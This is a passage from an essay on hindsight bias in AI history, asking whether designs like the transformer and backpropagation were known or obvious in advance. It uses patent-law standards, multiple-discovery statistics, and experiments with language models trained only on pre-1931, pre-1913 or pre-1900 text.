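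This doesn't settle the matter, because the order of the list clearly affected people. The real design came second, and 90% of that group called the first one obvious. When a fourth group wrote down their own ideas before seeing the list, the share who called the real design obvious rose to 58%. Still, the test suggests that it would be useful to look at successful designs from old AI research alongside their rivals.

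The transformer had plenty of rivals in 2017. In May, a month before the transformer paper, Facebook researchers published a translation system based on convolutional networks that was more accurate than Google's LSTM system and much faster. In October, Hinton and two colleagues presented capsule networks, a new design for recognising images, to great excitement. A 2016 DeepMind paper in Nature had described a network with a separate memory. A sensible researcher could have chosen to pursue any of these. But people mainly remember the ideas that succeeded, so most accounts of how language models developed leave the others out and make the transformer look like the only option.

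Old texts cause a different problem, because readers can fill in details that the authors left out. The earlier table of ideas lists Claude Shannon as the source of next-word prediction, in 1948. Shannon produced English-like text by choosing each word according to the one before it, but he did this by hand, looking words up in a book. He wanted to illustrate a theory of communication, and remarked that going one step further would take enormous labour. To see GPT in that passage, a reader has to add the neural network, the training procedure and most of the purpose.

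An experiment that Mandel cites shows how easily this happens. People tapped out the rhythms of well-known songs and expected listeners to recognise half of them, but the listeners recognised only 3%. The tappers could hear the tune in their heads, much as a modern reader of Shannon already knows the rest of the recipe.

People also forget how much work it takes to make an idea work in practice. In late 2021, Meta set out to train a model as large as GPT-3, with OpenAI's published description to follow and about a thousand newer chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times, and they had to keep adjusting the learning rate when training became unstable. We know this because Meta published the team's logbook. Most labs don't publish theirs, so to outsiders it seems that they just made the model bigger.

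### A retrospective from 2031

In 2021 a member of an online forum asked others to imagine that AGI had arrived within ten years and to explain why it had obviously been close. One answer was an essay dated July 12, 2031, whose narrator says that researchers already knew every element of general intelligence by 2021: information about the world, a way to predict part of the data from the rest and learn from the errors, and a way to run a predictive model in reverse to find out how to bring about a desired result. According to the narrator, AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, already had nearly everything a superintelligence needed and "was just small."

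This case is useful because the text predates the events it describes, so readers can check both its predictions and its claims about the recipe.

The recipe is partly right. Seven of the eight ideas in the earlier table were in print by 2021, and making models larger kept working, which many researchers had doubted. But the narrator's three elements are so general that they barely distinguish 2021 from 1990, when Elman's small network also had data, made predictions and learned from its errors by backpropagation. The list omits the transformer and training on human feedback, and reinforcement learning on reasoning had not yet appeared in 2021.

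The claim about AlphaGo is weaker. AlphaGo learned by playing a game with fixed rules and a clear winner, so a bigger version would have been better only at Go.

The narrator also over-reads *Reward is Enough*, a real paper from 2021, as a fairly rigorous warning that existing models could scale up without limit. *Reward is Enough* presents the hypothesis that maximising reward could be enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. It contains no experiments on scaling and no method for building a general-purpose system.

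The predictions did much worse:

| Narrator's version | What happened |
|---|---|
| Networks with 100 trillion parameters by 2022 | Google's PaLM, one of the largest language models of 2022, had 540 billion |
| First real AGI in 2023, with a quadrillion parameters | GPT-4 came out in 2023 and scored 27 out of 100 on Khoja and Hiscott's definition of AGI |
| Developers hold back from using AGI until 2025 because of safety concerns | Companies kept releasing stronger models throughout |

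The author got the network sizes by extending a trend from GPT in 2018 to a supposed 32-trillion-parameter network in 2021. The 32-trillion figure came from ZeRO-Infinity, software for fitting very large models onto a cluster of chips, but nobody had used it to train a model of that size.

Another forum member immediately objected that a quadrillion-parameter model would take about a million times GPT-3's training compute, and that nobody would spend that much by 2023. That much compute is 3 × 10²⁹ operations, or roughly 460 times the earlier estimate for Astra. DeepMind's 2022 rule gives an even higher requirement of 1.2 × 10³² operations. The same critic pointed out that the narrator had left out the work of building the supercomputers, writing the software and persuading the budget committee.

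If Astra counts as AGI, the narrator's forecast was three years early, which is better than most experts' forecasts. But the narrator was wrong about how AGI would be reached. The narrator says someone proved that general intelligence is impossible much below the size of a cat's brain, which the essay puts at around 32 trillion parameters. A training run of Astra's size would suit a model with about 2 trillion.

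The essay's author wrote with certainty on purpose, to sound like someone writing after the event, and acknowledged that "the narrator is suffering from a degree of hindsight bias." The author also admitted to inventing a couple of breakthroughs, including a method for a model to improve itself by checking the implications of its beliefs. So even in the story, researchers in 2021 did not have everything they needed.

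In January 2023, a commenter who seems to be the same author used an estimate of ChatGPT's IQ to argue that the scenario had been, if anything, too cautious. By then the deadline for 100 trillion parameters had passed. People can easily remember a forecast's general direction and forget its numbers.

In another retrospective from the discussion, AGI comes from a new algorithm that a single researcher trains on one chip in under a month, and that narrator also thinks it should have been foreseeable. AGI came almost entirely from size in the earlier story and from a clever algorithm in this one, yet both stories start from the AI of 2021 and make the outcome look obvious. Fischhoff's students similarly judged whichever outcome they were given for the war with the Gurkhas to have been more likely.

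### Dismissing what later worked

Predictions made at the time can also be wrong, so correcting for hindsight bias does not mean trusting them. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, recalled in 2022 that when a professor asked him around 2014 or 2015 about deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, he said it looked like every earlier wave of excitement about AI. He predicted that the algorithms would prove finicky and unreliable, and that the excitement would fade. After about ten years, he thought, someone would show that the method was equivalent to some known statistical model, and it would become one more standard tool.

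In 2014, Wentworth had reason to expect a slump in neural networks, because two earlier waves of enthusiasm had faded and the networks of the time were finicky. In hindsight, Wentworth may seem to have missed clear signs of what was coming, since AlexNet had already won its contest and researchers published attention for translation that year. Wentworth later judged that the forecast had been basically correct until the transformer arrived and the slump never came. But that judgment relies on a memory seven or eight years old, and people tend to remember their forecasts as better than they were.

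By 2022 Wentworth thought deep learning was about one transformer-sized advance away from human-level AI, and gave a 20–30% chance that it would arrive within about five years. It is unclear whether that advance has happened, since Khoja and Hiscott rated the first reasoning models as a smaller step than the transformer.

Experts in the field made similar mistakes. Hinton was wrong about backpropagation in 1982, and Irpan was wrong in 2020 about getting text predictors to follow instructions. Both had sensible reasons and understood the methods better than almost anyone.

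People also remember dismissals selectively, so such stories can make it seem that sceptics are always wrong. In 1982 Japan launched its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason by logic. Some researchers doubted that it would lead to intelligent machines, and hardly anyone quotes them now, even though the project ended without doing so.

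## What in the historical record would show that a design was known or obvious?

Mandel's mock jurors judged obviousness by impression, and knowing the answer swayed them. Patent examiners must instead argue from dated documents, and they apply two separate standards.

### Known or merely obvious

Anticipation is the stricter standard. Under the US patent office's novelty guidance, *Detailed Discussion of AIA 35 U.S.C. 102(a) and (b)*, a single earlier document must disclose every element of the invention, in the same arrangement, and in enough detail for a person of ordinary skill to build it without undue experimentation. Examiners may not combine several documents, and according to *State of the art pursuant to Art. 54(2)*, xepc.eu's copy of the European guidelines, they may not even combine two versions described in the same document unless it suggests doing so. The European Patent Office's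 *Enabling disclosure of a prior-art document* adds that the document must have been detailed enough to build from on its own date, given the general knowledge of the time. A 1991 paper that readers can follow only with knowledge from 2017 would fail this test.

The standard also doesn't require the earlier author to have built the design, shown that it works or known what it was good for. That makes sense for patents, because the public already had the design. It is too lenient for estimating how much research remained, since a team with an untested design may still have a lot to learn before anyone would pay to build it.

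Patent examiners may combine documents when judging whether an invention was obvious. Under the USPTO's *Examination Guidelines for Determining Obviousness Under 35 U.S.C. 103*, they establish what earlier work contained, how the invention differs from it, and how skilled an ordinary worker in the field was. They then decide whether an imaginary worker with that skill, ordinary creativity and knowledge of all the relevant literature would have got from the earlier work to the invention. A combination of familiar parts is probably obvious if it does no more than people would have predicted.

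The European Patent Office's *Could-would approach* treats an invention as obvious only if something in the earlier work would have prompted a skilled person to arrive at it "in the expectation of some improvement or advantage." Showing that they could have arrived at it is not enough. Gwern's *Timing Technology* quotes Palmer Luckey, who founded the virtual-reality company Oculus, as saying that someone could have built the Oculus headset in 2007 for a few thousand dollars, but that nobody was paying attention. By his account, the headset met the "could" condition in 2007 but not the "would" condition.

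Courts also accept indirect evidence, though not all of it points the same way.

| Evidence | Suggests the invention was | Weakness when applied to AI |
|---|---|---|
| People had wanted a solution for a long time | Not obvious | They may have lacked fast computers, not the idea |
| Others tried and failed | Not obvious | Their machines or data sets may have been too small |
| The results surprised people | Not obvious | Few researchers write down what they expect |
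| Several people found it independently at about the same time | Obvious | They may have been gambling |

The European Patent Office's *Long-felt need; commercial success* covers the first row, and the USPTO lists the first three. IPWatchdog's *Simultaneous Invention as Secondary Evidence of Obviousness* (2019) traces the last row, simultaneous invention, to a 1925 US Supreme Court decision about chutes that carried wet concrete around building sites. Several builders had separately applied for patents on such devices within a short time. The court took this as persuasive evidence that the idea needed only ordinary engineering skill.

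In August 2012, researchers at the University of California showed that the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 could cut DNA in a test tube. Within months, six groups had it working in the cells of eukaryotes, which include plants and animals. By contrast with the previous case, the US appeals court for patents upheld a finding that this step was not obvious, in the Federal Circuit's *University of California v. Broad Institute, Inc* (2018). The six successes were strong evidence that researchers had a reason to try, but they did not prove that anyone had expected to succeed. Jennifer Doudna, one of the Californian inventors, had said her team wasn't sure the tool would work in eukaryotes, and the university's own expert witness had written in September 2012 that this remained to be seen. Researchers had also spent 16 years trying to adapt a comparable bacterial system, with limited results.

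The judges acknowledged that some evidence supported the opposite conclusion, but said it was not their job to reweigh it. Their distinction between having a reason to try something and expecting it to work is still useful. In 2020 many researchers had a reason to try a much larger language model, but far fewer expected it to become a useful assistant.

### The transformer of 1991

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM, says he published a form of transformer in March 1991. In his paper, a slow network reads the input and keeps changing the parameters of a fast network, so those parameters serve as a short-term memory. To make each change, the slow network produces two lists of numbers, multiplies every number in one by every number in the other, and adds the resulting grid to the fast network's parameters.

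Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, worked out how this relates to attention. A transformer turns each word into a key k, a value v and a query q, all of them lists of numbers. To process word t, it compares that word's query with the key of every word so far, and uses the scores to take a weighted average of the values:

output = Σᵢ softmax(kᵢ · qₜ) vᵢ

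The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. Without it, the order of the multiplication can change:

output = Σᵢ vᵢ (kᵢ · qₜ) = (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) qₜ = Wₜqₜ, where Wₜ = Wₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

The rule for W is the 1991 rule, with W as the fast network's parameters.

A small example shows that the 1991 rule matches attention without softmax, and that adding softmax lets a network pick out one word from many. Suppose two words have the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the values 10 and 20, and the query is (2, 1). Attention without softmax gives 2 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 40. The 1991 rule stores (10, 0) + (0, 20) = (10, 20), and multiplying this by the query also gives 40. With softmax, the weights are 73% and 27%, and the output is 12.7. If the query is five times as strong, the output without softmax rises to 200. With softmax, over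 99% of the weight goes to the first word, and the output is 10.07, very close to that word's value.

The 1991 model had no softmax. In Schlag and colleagues' account, it also had no separate query, because the fast network worked directly on the input. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, a later review by Irie and Gershman (2025), does include a query in its version of the model. The 1991 model also lacked the transformer's parallel attention heads, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and layer normalisation.

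Schmidhuber still has a reasonable case. Irie and Gershman call the 1991 model an unnormalised version of the "linear transformer", introduced in 2020, which replaces softmax with something simpler, and they add that later work found the normalisation unnecessary. Older memory models also stored patterns by multiplying pairs of lists, but according to Schlag and colleagues their designers fixed the patterns in advance, whereas the 1991 network learned what to store. The approach also has a practical advantage, since the computation it needs grows in proportion to the length of the text, rather than with the square of the length as in ordinary attention. Several recent designs, such as Mamba2 and DeltaNet, update their memory in much the same way.

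However, Irie and Gershman acknowledge that the linear transformer mostly performs worse than the ordinary one in practice. Schlag and colleagues derived one reason. If each key is a list of 64 numbers, as in the 2017 transformer, the linear transformer's memory can hold at most 64 items before they interfere with one another. An ordinary transformer stores every key and value separately, so it doesn't have this limit.

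The argument from equivalence also makes it too easy to call a design known. Irie and Gershman trace the same algebra to a 1964 paper on kernel machines, an older kind of learning program. If a design counts as known whenever somebody can later rearrange an old formula into it, then attention was known in 1964, and both Schmidhuber's claim and Google's fail.

So the 1991 paper does not anticipate the transformer. A reader in 1991 could have built the network it describes, but that network would not have had softmax attention. The network is much closer to the linear transformer of 2020, though it lacks the normalisation and it is unclear whether it has an equivalent of the query.

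Crediting someone as a forerunner takes far less than this, and people outside Schmidhuber's group do give such credit. Raschka, in *About LayerNorm Variants in the Original Transformer Paper*, includes the 1991 paper among historical tidbits about language models. akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, matches Schmidhuber's publications of that period with present-day systems, with a subtitle about not erasing "the decades that made it scale." Neither the 2021 paper nor the later review is an outside opinion, because Schmidhuber co-wrote the first and Kazuki Irie co-wrote both. This hardly matters for the algebra, which anyone can check in a few lines, but it matters more for the wording, because calling a 1991 network a kind of transformer already settles part of the argument.

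### Was the transformer obvious in May 2017?

Google applied for a patent on the transformer on May 23, 2017, about three weeks before "Attention Is All You Need" came out. By then, researchers had already published most of the design's components.

| Part | In print since | Original use |
|---|---|---|
| Attention added to a recurrent network | 2014 | Translation |
| Several layers of attention, with no recurrent pass over the words | 2015 | Answering simple questions, predicting text |
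| Residual connections | 2015 | Image recognition |
| Self-attention, in which the words of a text attend to one another | 2016 | Reading and comparing sentences |
| Layer normalisation | 2016 | Recurrent networks |
| Translation without a recurrent network | October 2016 | DeepMind's ByteNet, built from convolutions |

The remaining steps were to use several attention heads at once, scale down the scores before the softmax and, most importantly, build an entire translator from attention, without recurrence or convolution. The extra heads helped but were not decisive. In Google's own tests, a model with a single head scored 0.9 points lower on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones.

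Researchers had a reason to try such a design, since both DeepMind and Facebook were already trying to replace slow recurrent networks. The Facebook system, posted two weeks before Google's patent application, already had residual connections, a way of marking word positions, and attention in every layer of the half that produces the translation. Replacing its convolutions with self-attention would have produced something close to a transformer.

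But Facebook's researchers didn't make that replacement, and it is hard to find evidence that many people expected it to work. Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-wrote one of the 2016 papers on self-attention and later the transformer paper, recalled years afterwards that the idea met some scepticism at Google, and that his father, a prominent computational linguist, didn't fully agree with him about it. Inventors may overstate how much they were doubted, so a sceptical email from the spring of 2017 would be stronger evidence. The transformer also performed better than a routine combination of known parts would be expected to. It scored 28.4 on English-to-German translation, two points above the best earlier system, which had combined several models.

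By the European test, the transformer was probably not obvious in May 2017, though it was close to obvious. The US patent office granted Google's patent in October 2019, so an examiner had found no earlier work that would block it. This is modest evidence, since examiners have little time for each application and courts overturn some of their decisions.

OpenAI's first GPT model is a better candidate for an obvious design. At the end of 2017 its parts were still in separate papers, so no single document described the whole design, but two other groups published closely related work before GPT appeared in June 2018. ULMFiT, published in January, trained a recurrent network to predict text and then adapted it to other tasks. ELMo, published in February, reused the internal numbers of a similar network. The three groups had evidently seen the same opportunity. Only GPT used a transformer, though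 another Google team had used the transformer's text-writing half on its own in January to compose Wikipedia articles.

### Multiple discovery

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently, such as calculus and the telephone. They argued that once a culture has the necessary parts, somebody will put them together. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal case. On this view, a discovery often has a single author because other people working on it stopped when they saw the answer in print. Gwern similarly says that most technology companies had several failed predecessors with the same idea.

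If Merton is right, the transformer would have arrived soon without Google. But a long list of multiple discoveries doesn't show that every discovery within reach gets made. The historian Derek de Solla Price illustrated this in 1963 by imagining a thousand blindfolded people, each reaching at random for one of a thousand apples. He compared the outcome with 264 multiple discoveries that Merton had studied.

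| People reaching for the same apple | Apples in Price's model | Discoveries in Merton's study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | Unknown |
| 1 | 368 | Unknown |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 or more | 4 | 17 |

The crude model fits surprisingly well except in the last row, where a few discoveries seem to have been especially conspicuous. In the model, about a quarter of the apples attract at least two people, while more than a third go unpicked. All the apples are equally easy to reach, so one that only a single person picked was no harder to get than the others. The absence of a second transformer in 2017 is therefore weak evidence that nobody else could have invented it.

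Backpropagation is a well-documented case of multiple discovery.

| Year | Who | What they used it for |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | Henry Kelley | Improving flight paths |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Tracking rounding errors in computer programs |
| 1974 | Paul Werbos | Fitting forecasting models |
| 1982 | Paul Werbos | Neural networks |
| 1985 | David Parker | Neural networks |
| 1985 | Yann LeCun | Neural networks (a close relative of the method) |
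| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams | Neural networks |

Linnainmaa's thesis, written in Finnish, contains backpropagation in general form. It anticipates the algorithm but not its use in training neural networks. By the mid-1980s, several people were applying the algorithm to networks within a few years of one another, which a court would count as evidence that this use was obvious.

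For the early 1960s, however, the evidence suggests the design was not obvious. Widrow and Hoff's long failure counts as the failure of others, and apparently nobody connected their work with the control engineers', though anyone who had read both could have. Hinton also had doubts in 1982, so this looks rather like the CRISPR case, where there was good reason to try but little expectation of success.

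The case also shows how much the number of discoverers depends on how the discovery is defined. Backpropagation for neural networks had four or five discoverers, or twice that many if every backward use of the chain rule counts. Critics have raised the same problem with Ogburn and Thomas's list. The transformer had many inventors if the term covers any network that learns what to store and retrieve, but only one team produced the exact design of June 2017.

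### Discoveries that nobody else was near

John Wentworth asked an online forum for examples of discoveries that nobody else was anywhere close to making. His tentative suggestions included Claude Shannon's information theory, which came twenty years after the nearest earlier work, and Einstein's special relativity.

The replies showed how hard such claims are to check. One person quoted Einstein's later opinion that special relativity was ripe for discovery in 1905. Another pointed out that Shannon and Einstein may have been so quick that their nearest competitors never got the chance to publish. Once a discovery is published, we can no longer observe what would have happened without it. After the transformer paper appeared online on June 12, 2017, any researcher who had been working towards the same design had little reason to finish.

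The exception is a discovery that people ignore. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, hardly anyone noticed, and three botanists reported similar results in 1900, so he was 34 years ahead. Discoveries that we can prove were far ahead of their time tend to have made the least difference, and Mendel's work probably did little to speed up biology because people ignored it.

Schmidhuber's 1991 network anticipated the linear transformer, which other researchers reached in 2020, about 29 years later. They got there by simplifying the transformer, so the delay doesn't measure how long people would have needed to find the idea from scratch. A 2016 paper had also connected fast weights, the mechanism in Schmidhuber's network, with a form of attention, but the transformer, published the following year, didn't use that connection.

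### Designs that nobody published

Some people say they worked out an important design years before anyone published it. In patent law, secret work like this generally doesn't make a later invention known, because the earlier work must have been public. It could still be good evidence that one person was able to reach the design with the knowledge of the time, depending on what proof the person can produce.

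A dated document shows at most that somebody had written down its contents by that date. People can change the dates on their own computer files, so a copy held by someone else, such as an email on a recipient's server, is more convincing. An unpublished document also has to meet the same standard as a published one. A note to "use attention for everything" does not describe a transformer, even if its author now remembers having meant one.

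A cryptographic commitment fixes a document's text without revealing it. The author runs the document through a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters, and publishes the string. Years later the author releases the document, and anyone can check that it produces the same string. With a modern hash function, no computer can feasibly find a different document that produces the same string.

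Scientists once used anagrams to establish priority, a much less reliable method. In 1610 Galileo sent out 37 scrambled letters that stood for a Latin sentence saying he had seen Saturn as a triple body. Johannes Kepler rearranged all 37 into a line hailing the twin companions of Mars. Astronomers found Mars's two moons in 1877, so a less honest author could have used the same letters to establish priority for either discovery.

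A hash doesn't have that weakness, but an author can publish many hashes and reveal only the design that turned out well. Ten yes-or-no choices about a network give 1,024 possible designs, and a computer can hash descriptions of all of them in under a second. A hash is therefore only impressive if the author shows that they published few others. Even then, it proves only that the author had the idea by a certain date, not that the design works or that the author was confident in it.

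A later build from the original notes can test whether a design works, provided that the builders don't improve it. Curtiss improved Langley's flying machine when he rebuilt it, so his version was not a fair test. London's Science Museum ran a better test when it built Charles Babbage's Difference Engine No. 2, a mechanical calculator he designed in the 1840s but never built. Its engineers followed the original drawings, corrected a few mistakes, and made the parts no more precisely than Victorian workshops could have. The calculating section worked in 1991. This is strong evidence that the design was sound, though not that Babbage could have found the money or patience to finish the machine.

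A team could test an old AI design in the same way, by building it from the notes using only methods published by the date of the notes, and recording everything it had to add. The team could use a faster computer if the claim is only about what researchers knew. If the design needs a new way of choosing starting values, a different optimiser and a softmax, those additions count as research that still had to be done.

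### A checklist

These steps apply to any claim that people already knew a design, or that it was obvious:

1. Write down the design's elements and how they fit together before looking at any old documents. Include the training procedure.
2. Fix the date, and use only documents that people could read by then.
3. Look for one document that contains every element in the right arrangement. If a skilled reader of the time could have built the design from it, the design was known.
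4. Check separately whether anyone had shown that the design worked at the scale in question. If nobody had, research remained even though the design was known.
5. If no single document is enough, take the closest one and list what is missing from it.
6. For each missing element, find something in print that would have prompted a skilled person to add it. That they could have added it is not enough.
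7. Look for what people expected at the time, especially rivals and sceptics. Letters, emails, grant applications and rejected papers are better than memories.
8. List the other designs that a sensible researcher might have tried instead, including those that failed.
9. Count independent discoverers, using the definition from step 1. Leave out anyone who had seen the answer, and don't treat a lone discoverer as proof that nobody else was close.
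10. For an unpublished design, ask who can confirm the date and how many other designs the author recorded. Then build it from the notes and count the additions.

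## Can experiments that withhold the answer show that a design was derivable?

To test whether anyone could have derived a design at an earlier date, one could give the problem to a solver who knows only what was in print then and see whether it reaches the later result. Rebuilding the design from old notes can show whether it works, but not whether it was derivable, because the builders already know what the idea led to. Human experts can't serve as the solver, since anyone able to attempt the problem has heard of the transformer, but a language model might, because its developers can exclude text written after a chosen date, called the knowledge cutoff, from its training data.

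Researchers have to train a new model on old text, even though it would be far cheaper to tell an ordinary model to pretend that it is 1910. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such a prompt does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only through cause and effect. For example, a model playing an investor in 1910 might avoid German bonds because its training data covers the First World War, even if it never mentions the war.

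### Relativity as a test

The best-known proposal, by Demis Hassabis, is to test whether a model that knew only the physics of 1911 could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, reports that Hassabis proposed this at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) describes a different version, in which the cutoff is 1901 and the targets are Einstein's 1905 papers on special relativity, the photoelectric effect and Brownian motion.

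Both versions leave a gap of about four years, but the cutoff date determines how much of the research has already been done. In 1907 Einstein published the central physical idea of general relativity, that no experiment inside a small closed room can distinguish gravity from steady acceleration. A model with a 1911 cutoff would start with that idea and would mainly have to find the mathematics, while a model with a 1901 cutoff would not even have special relativity.

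In May 2026, five researchers published a fuller protocol, which they called the Einstein test:

1. The developers submit their system's design and training procedure.
2. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough, without telling the developers which, and collects everything known before it.
3. The testers describe the problems that scientists of the time could not solve. They must avoid stressing facts that only turned out to matter later.
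4. The system may ask for experiments. The experts supply the results if the data existed, or if scientists could have collected it with the techniques of the period. If not, the system may design another experiment, which the experts then have to carry out.
5. The run ends when the system announces success, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

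The rule on experiments is generous to the solver. In 1911 astronomers had the equipment to photograph stars near the eclipsed Sun, and Einstein asked them to, but rain and then a war prevented this until 1919. A solver with a 1911 cutoff could ask for those photographs on its first day. They would show starlight bending about twice as much as Einstein predicted in 1911, giving the solver a strong hint that Einstein lacked. It would be fairer to deduct some of the solver's allotted time for each experiment. The protocol leaves others to set limits on time and resources.

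### Models that stop at 1900, 1913 and 1930

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a 3.3-billion-parameter model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it descriptions of things physicists could already observe, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. He also gave it the thought experiment about a lift that helped Einstein towards general relativity. 张 reports that the model once suggested that light breaks up into a great many separate pulses, close to the idea of light quanta. Mostly it failed, imitating the phrasing of old physics books without capturing how the phenomena were related.

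The near miss is less impressive than it sounds, because Newton had described light as a stream of particles and books from before 1900 therefore contain something similar. People also picked that answer out of many because they know about quanta. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) shows how easily such fragments turn up. A model with 110 million parameters, trained only on text that put the Earth at the centre of the universe, occasionally produced phrases close to the idea that the Earth moves, but never a coherent argument for it. Further training on Earth-centred astronomy made the phrases rarer.

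Talkie-1930, the model of pre-1931 English mentioned earlier, is much larger, with 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, its makers Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford suggest asking it to come up with later ideas, such as the helicopter in a 1935 patent or those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computation, but they report no results from doing so.

Researchers tested whether Talkie could learn to program, a clever choice of subject because digital computers did not exist in 1930. The problems were short Python exercises from a set called HumanEval. Each model saw a few examples of other Python functions and had 100 attempts at each problem. Models trained on old text did far worse than models trained on the web, which is full of code. The models trained on old text improved slowly as training compute grew, but all their correct answers were either single lines or small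 changes to the examples.

Talkie's best answer was to a cipher problem. Given a function that moves every letter five places forward in the alphabet, it wrote the function that moves them back by changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, and it may. But a model that copies the example and occasionally changes a character could also produce the answer in 100 attempts. Counting how often Talkie made other, useless changes would help show which explanation is right.

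Talkie's makers also built a "modern twin" with the same design and training compute, but trained it on text from the web. Talkie did worse than its twin on tests of knowledge, and removing the questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half the gap. Scanning errors probably explain some of the rest. In the makers' experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine-read text learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on the same books typed out by people, and simple cleaning raised this to 70%.

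A twin would be just as useful in a test of general relativity. If a model of the same size that had read about the theory still couldn't explain it, then the failure of a model trained only on text up to 1911 would be no evidence that the physics of the time was insufficient to derive it.

### Measuring leakage

Later knowledge can reach a model trained on old texts through post-training as well as through the texts themselves. Talkie's makers used one version of Claude to grade its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, an earlier, smaller Talkie spoke in numbered lists like those on websites. Machina Mirabilis learned to converse from answers that modern models had written freely, so some of the physics in its answers may be newer than the texts it was first trained on.

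Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took great care to avoid this. Their TypewriterLM has 7.2 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. In post-training, each answer could use only words from a single old passage, plus a short list of words like "the" and "this". Modern models helped write some of the questions, but not the wording of the answers.

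The team then tested their own model and several others on historical events from 1700 to 2025. They started with 2,344 events and kept 1,744 that a modern model could describe and date correctly. In the table, an event counts as recalled if the model adds something correct to the description in the question. The science questions are the harder half of a school-level test, where guessing scores about 25%.

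| Model | Cutoff | Science questions right | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machina Mirabilis | 1900 | 23.9% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 27.9% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 35.6% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

(The science scores are for each model before post-training, and the others are for a version after it.)

The low figures in the last column may partly reflect poor recall, since a model that recalls little of its training text also recalls little of what leaked into it. Dividing the last column by the one before it is a crude correction. This gives 1.5% for Machina Mirabilis, 3% for TypewriterLM and 1.7% for Talkie, so TypewriterLM, which had the strictest post-training, may have had the most leakage in its training text. But the counts are tiny, and TypewriterLM's 0.6% in the last column is about seven events.

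Luo and colleagues traced two of the leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other serials. The library's records dated each volume by the year its series began, so volumes published decades later passed the filter. Questions about famous events can also miss much of the leaked material. Talkie scored under 1%, yet it can list laws that President Roosevelt signed in the 1930s and give some information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. A single physics textbook that slipped through would invalidate a test of whether a model could derive relativity, without affecting these scores.

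The science scores matter more for now. Machina Mirabilis did no better than guessing on school questions, so its failure to derive relativity was to be expected even if relativity was derivable. The models' training texts also contain little physics. Royal Society papers make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's text, and all three models learned almost entirely from English, while Einstein, Planck and many of the physicists they were responding to published mainly in German.

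### Recognising an answer

Researchers would not need old models if they could disguise a problem so well that a modern model failed to recognise it. Mishra, Sahu and colleagues take this approach in *AInstein*, recasting landmark discoveries as puzzles that omit the field's vocabulary.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured how much the vocabulary helps. A model with 20 billion parameters had to identify which of two rival theories reinterpreted the existing description of the facts, in three historical cases and two invented ones. One condition gave the model the real names of everything. Another replaced the names with meaningless labels but still gave figures for how well each theory fitted the data. The last removed those figures as well. Each case had twelve trials, and random guessing would score 50%.

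| Case | Names shown | Names hidden | Names and fit hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The model was right 87% of the time when it saw the names, and did about as well as guessing when they were hidden. Relativity was the exception, because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) identifies it whatever the symbols are called. Without the relativity trials, the score with names hidden drops to 35%. Hiding names can therefore fail to disguise exactly the discoveries that people most want to test. The transformer would probably be one of them, since its attention formula is at least as recognisable.

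*Null Controls* concludes that, on these five cases, the model behaved as though it was recalling the answer instead of judging. The invented cases don't quite fit that explanation, because if they really were new, the model had nothing to recall, yet it got 83% of them right with names. Names also carry information, such as the fact that dust absorbs light, which is lost when "dust" becomes "quantity B". The experiment therefore shows that a high score with names is poor evidence of derivation, but a low score without them may partly reflect the problem being harder.

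*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) keeps ordinary words but withholds the answer by changing the laws of physics. Three leading models of early 2026 read everyday descriptions of what happens in a made-up world, then had to work out its rules and use them to make predictions. Six of 15 attempts passed in a world where force depends on speed instead of acceleration, as did 6 of 15 in a world that follows Aristotle's physics. None passed in a more complicated invented world, where the models nearly always predicted the right direction of change but often got the amount wrong by slipping back into real physics. Knowing the real answer can evidently hurt a solver as well as help it. Stronger models have since replaced all three and would probably do better.

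### What success and failure would prove

If a model with a 1911 cutoff wrote down general relativity, the first suspicion would be that later text had leaked into its training data, and the next that the prompt was leading. Hla's lift prompt is leading, because choosing that thought experiment out of all possible ones was a large part of Einstein's achievement. Even texts that all predate the cutoff can help too much, because libraries keep, and volunteers scan, what later readers thought important. The surviving record therefore probably contains more of the successful line of thought, and less of its forgotten rivals, than a physicist would have met in 1911.

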